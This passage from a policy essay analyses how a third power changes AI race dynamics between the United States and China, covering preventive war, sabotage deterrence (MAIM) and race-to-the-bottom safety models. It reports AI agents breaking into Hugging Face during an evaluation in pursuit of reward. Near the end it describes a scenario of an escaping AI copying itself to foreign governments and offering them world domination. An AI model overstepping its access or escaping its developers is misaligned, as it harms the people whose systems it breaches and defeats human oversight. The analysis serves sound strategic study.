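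Suppose again that A has 45 units of power, B has 35 and C has 20, and that B's chance of prevailing in a confrontation equals its share of the power involved. Against A alone, B's chance is 35 out of 80, or about 44 per cent. If C joins A, it falls to 35 per cent. Suppose also that a war would reduce B's expected outcome by 20 points. B can then expect 24 points (44 − 20) if it fights before C changes sides, and 35 if it waits and avoids war, so it should wait.

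Now suppose C's help would give A a decisive lead and reduce B's chance to almost nothing. Fighting now is still worth 24 and waiting is worth close to zero, so B should fight. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) traces this kind of preventive war to a commitment problem. A and C might promise never to use their new strength against B, but once they are stronger, B has no way to hold them to that promise.

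Changes of alignment alone therefore do not make an attack worthwhile in this example. They become dangerous when combined with a belief, correct or not, that the lead will be final.

Whether B should fight also depends on how much it would lose in a war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and if B's loss were worth more than 44 points, it should not fight in either case. Rendall and colleagues add that governments without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that a strike might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. But they think a government might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, because so many advanced chips are made there.

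### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states can prevent any one of them from taking a decisive lead in AI. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, attack power plants or data centres. No state would make the bid because each would expect its rivals to respond this way.

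MAIM is controversial even with two players. Analysts disagree about whether a cyberattack could stop a large AI project, and a missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that MAIM is supposed to prevent. Adding a third player removes one difficulty but creates others.

A state that has been sabotaged has to work out who did it. If it has only one rival, it just needs to rule out accidents and criminals, but with two it may retaliate against the wrong state. If both are equally likely suspects and the forensic evidence identifies the right one four times out of five, one retaliation in five hits an innocent country. A state might even sabotage one rival in a way that implicates the other, to provoke a fight between them. Cold War strategists worried about something similar, which they called catalytic war.

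An AI system could also carry out an attack that no government ordered. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory's systems in the same way, Beijing could easily think Washington had ordered the attack.

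With three rivals, it is also less clear who would carry out a threat of sabotage. Suppose A makes a bid for dominance, and stopping it is worth 10 to each of B and C. Either could stop it by sabotage, but would lose 5 by doing so, mostly because A would retaliate. If B were A's only rival, it would act. With two rivals, each hopes the other will act, which game theorists call a volunteer's dilemma. If B and C are equally placed and can't agree on who goes first, the standard solution is for each to act half the time. Neither would then act a quarter of the time, leaving A's bid unopposed.

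By the same logic, C can benefit from waiting. If A and B damage each other's projects, C catches up without doing anything, like the weakest player in Shubik's three-person duel. But if A's project is close to a decisive lead, C may lose everything by waiting.

The advantage of a third player for MAIM is a second chance for sabotage to succeed. If B's attempt at sabotage would work 60 per cent of the time, A has a 40 per cent chance of getting through. If C would also try, with the same odds and by independent means, A's chance drops to 16 per cent. Whether a third power strengthens or weakens the deterrent therefore depends mostly on whether B and C have agreed on their roles in advance. Long-standing partners could do that, but states that change sides every few years probably could not, since neither would want to show the other how it planned to get into A's systems.

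Allies' data centres cause a further problem, because a rival could be more tempted to attack them than those on a great power's own territory. An attack on American chips in Abu Dhabi might not lead to the same response as an attack on American soil, such as on a computing centre in Texas. Countries that host a great power's computers to gain influence may also be making themselves the first target.

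### Races with more than two competitors

Competitors can also cause a disaster without attacking each other, by cutting corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster for everyone with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level.

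The teams also differ in how much they mind losing. "Enmity" is 0 if a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely, and 1 if it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice comes down to

safety = lead over the second team / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took more precautions than this, the second team would do better by dropping its own and winning. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can double its precautions, and the risk drops to 40 per cent.

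An extra competitor makes the race closer on average. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams falls from a third with two teams to a quarter with three. With maximum enmity, adding the third team raises the average risk from 67 to 75 per cent. More surprisingly, Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

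Their model has no alliances, but it can illustrate how one might change the risk. Suppose the three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is at its maximum. The leader is ahead by 0.3, so the risk is 70 per cent. If the two weaker teams combine and reach 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the third team instead joins the leader and raises the leader's capability to 1.0, the lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 per cent.

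In a race for speed, the third power does most harm by helping the runner-up, whereas in the preventive-war argument it does most harm by joining the leader, because the power left out then loses hope of catching up. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model can't attack each other, while in the preventive-war example nobody can lower the risk by being more careful. A third power deciding whom to join would have to judge which danger was greater. Between nuclear powers, cutting corners on safety seems more likely than a preventive attack, because it needs no single major decision and a government can always tell itself that its safeguards are good enough.

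*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that AI will soon automate AI research and that governments will fail to agree on limits. It expects one of three outcomes: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is falling behind attacks, or humans lose control of AI. In its account, middle powers can neither compete with the leaders nor deter them alone, so their security depends on decisions made elsewhere. These conclusions depend heavily on the paper's assumptions, especially that a lead keeps growing. The 2026 analysis by Rendall and colleagues concentrates on the United States and China. Neither work focuses on a third power changing sides, so the effect of realignment on an AI race still has to be worked out mostly by adapting older models.

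*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing policy game in which people act for governments and AI companies. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them last. Good cybersecurity was crucial, and unexpected crises changed the course of many games. These findings are the organisers' impressions, and the players knew that nobody would really be hurt. Much of the three-way tension in such a game also comes from companies, which governments can regulate, whereas a third state would answer to neither side.

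### How a third power could make the rivalry safer

In Wagner's model, a neutral state that would side with the victim of any attack makes attacking pointless. An AI power with spare computing capacity could similarly help deter sabotage by promising to lend that capacity to whichever side was attacked. There would be less reason to launch a cyberattack if it could delay a training run by only a few weeks instead of six months. The third power would have to make the same promise to both sides and keep enough capacity free to honour it. Keeping the promise would also be risky, since the saboteur might attack the lender next.

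A third power trusted by both rivals could also examine the evidence before either retaliates, making retaliation against the wrong state less likely. In Armstrong's model, a team takes more risks when it knows a rival is close behind. Proof that the rival is taking proper precautions could have the opposite effect. If the same investigators also audited limits on training, they would therefore do best to report on safety and reveal as little as possible about who was ahead.

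Wagner's result on binding agreements complicates this hope. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help states make commitments they cannot break. If so, Washington and Beijing could use it to limit dangerous systems, but any two powers could also use it to make a reliable deal against the third. Better verification would help with either kind of agreement.

The strongest reason to expect restraint is that all three powers might lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race brings three risks: a rival may win it, it may lead to war, and the winner may be unable to control what it has built. The last risk falls on everyone, including the state in front. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

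If leaders share this fear, it should affect how they see changes of alignment. A government that thinks the winner of a race is likely to lose control has less to gain from a partner that helps it go faster, and less reason to envy a rival that finds one. But Trump, who has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", presumably isn't thinking mainly of a disaster common to all. A state that fears a rival's victory more than an accident will keep racing, and one such state among three is enough to make the other two doubt the value of slowing down.

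A state shut out by the other two could also make a loss of control over AI worse. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested that an AI trying to escape its developers might send copies of itself to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and offer to help them dominate the world. A state that two stronger powers had just excluded would fit that description best, so those powers would have a reason not to leave it with nothing, even if they agreed completely about safety.
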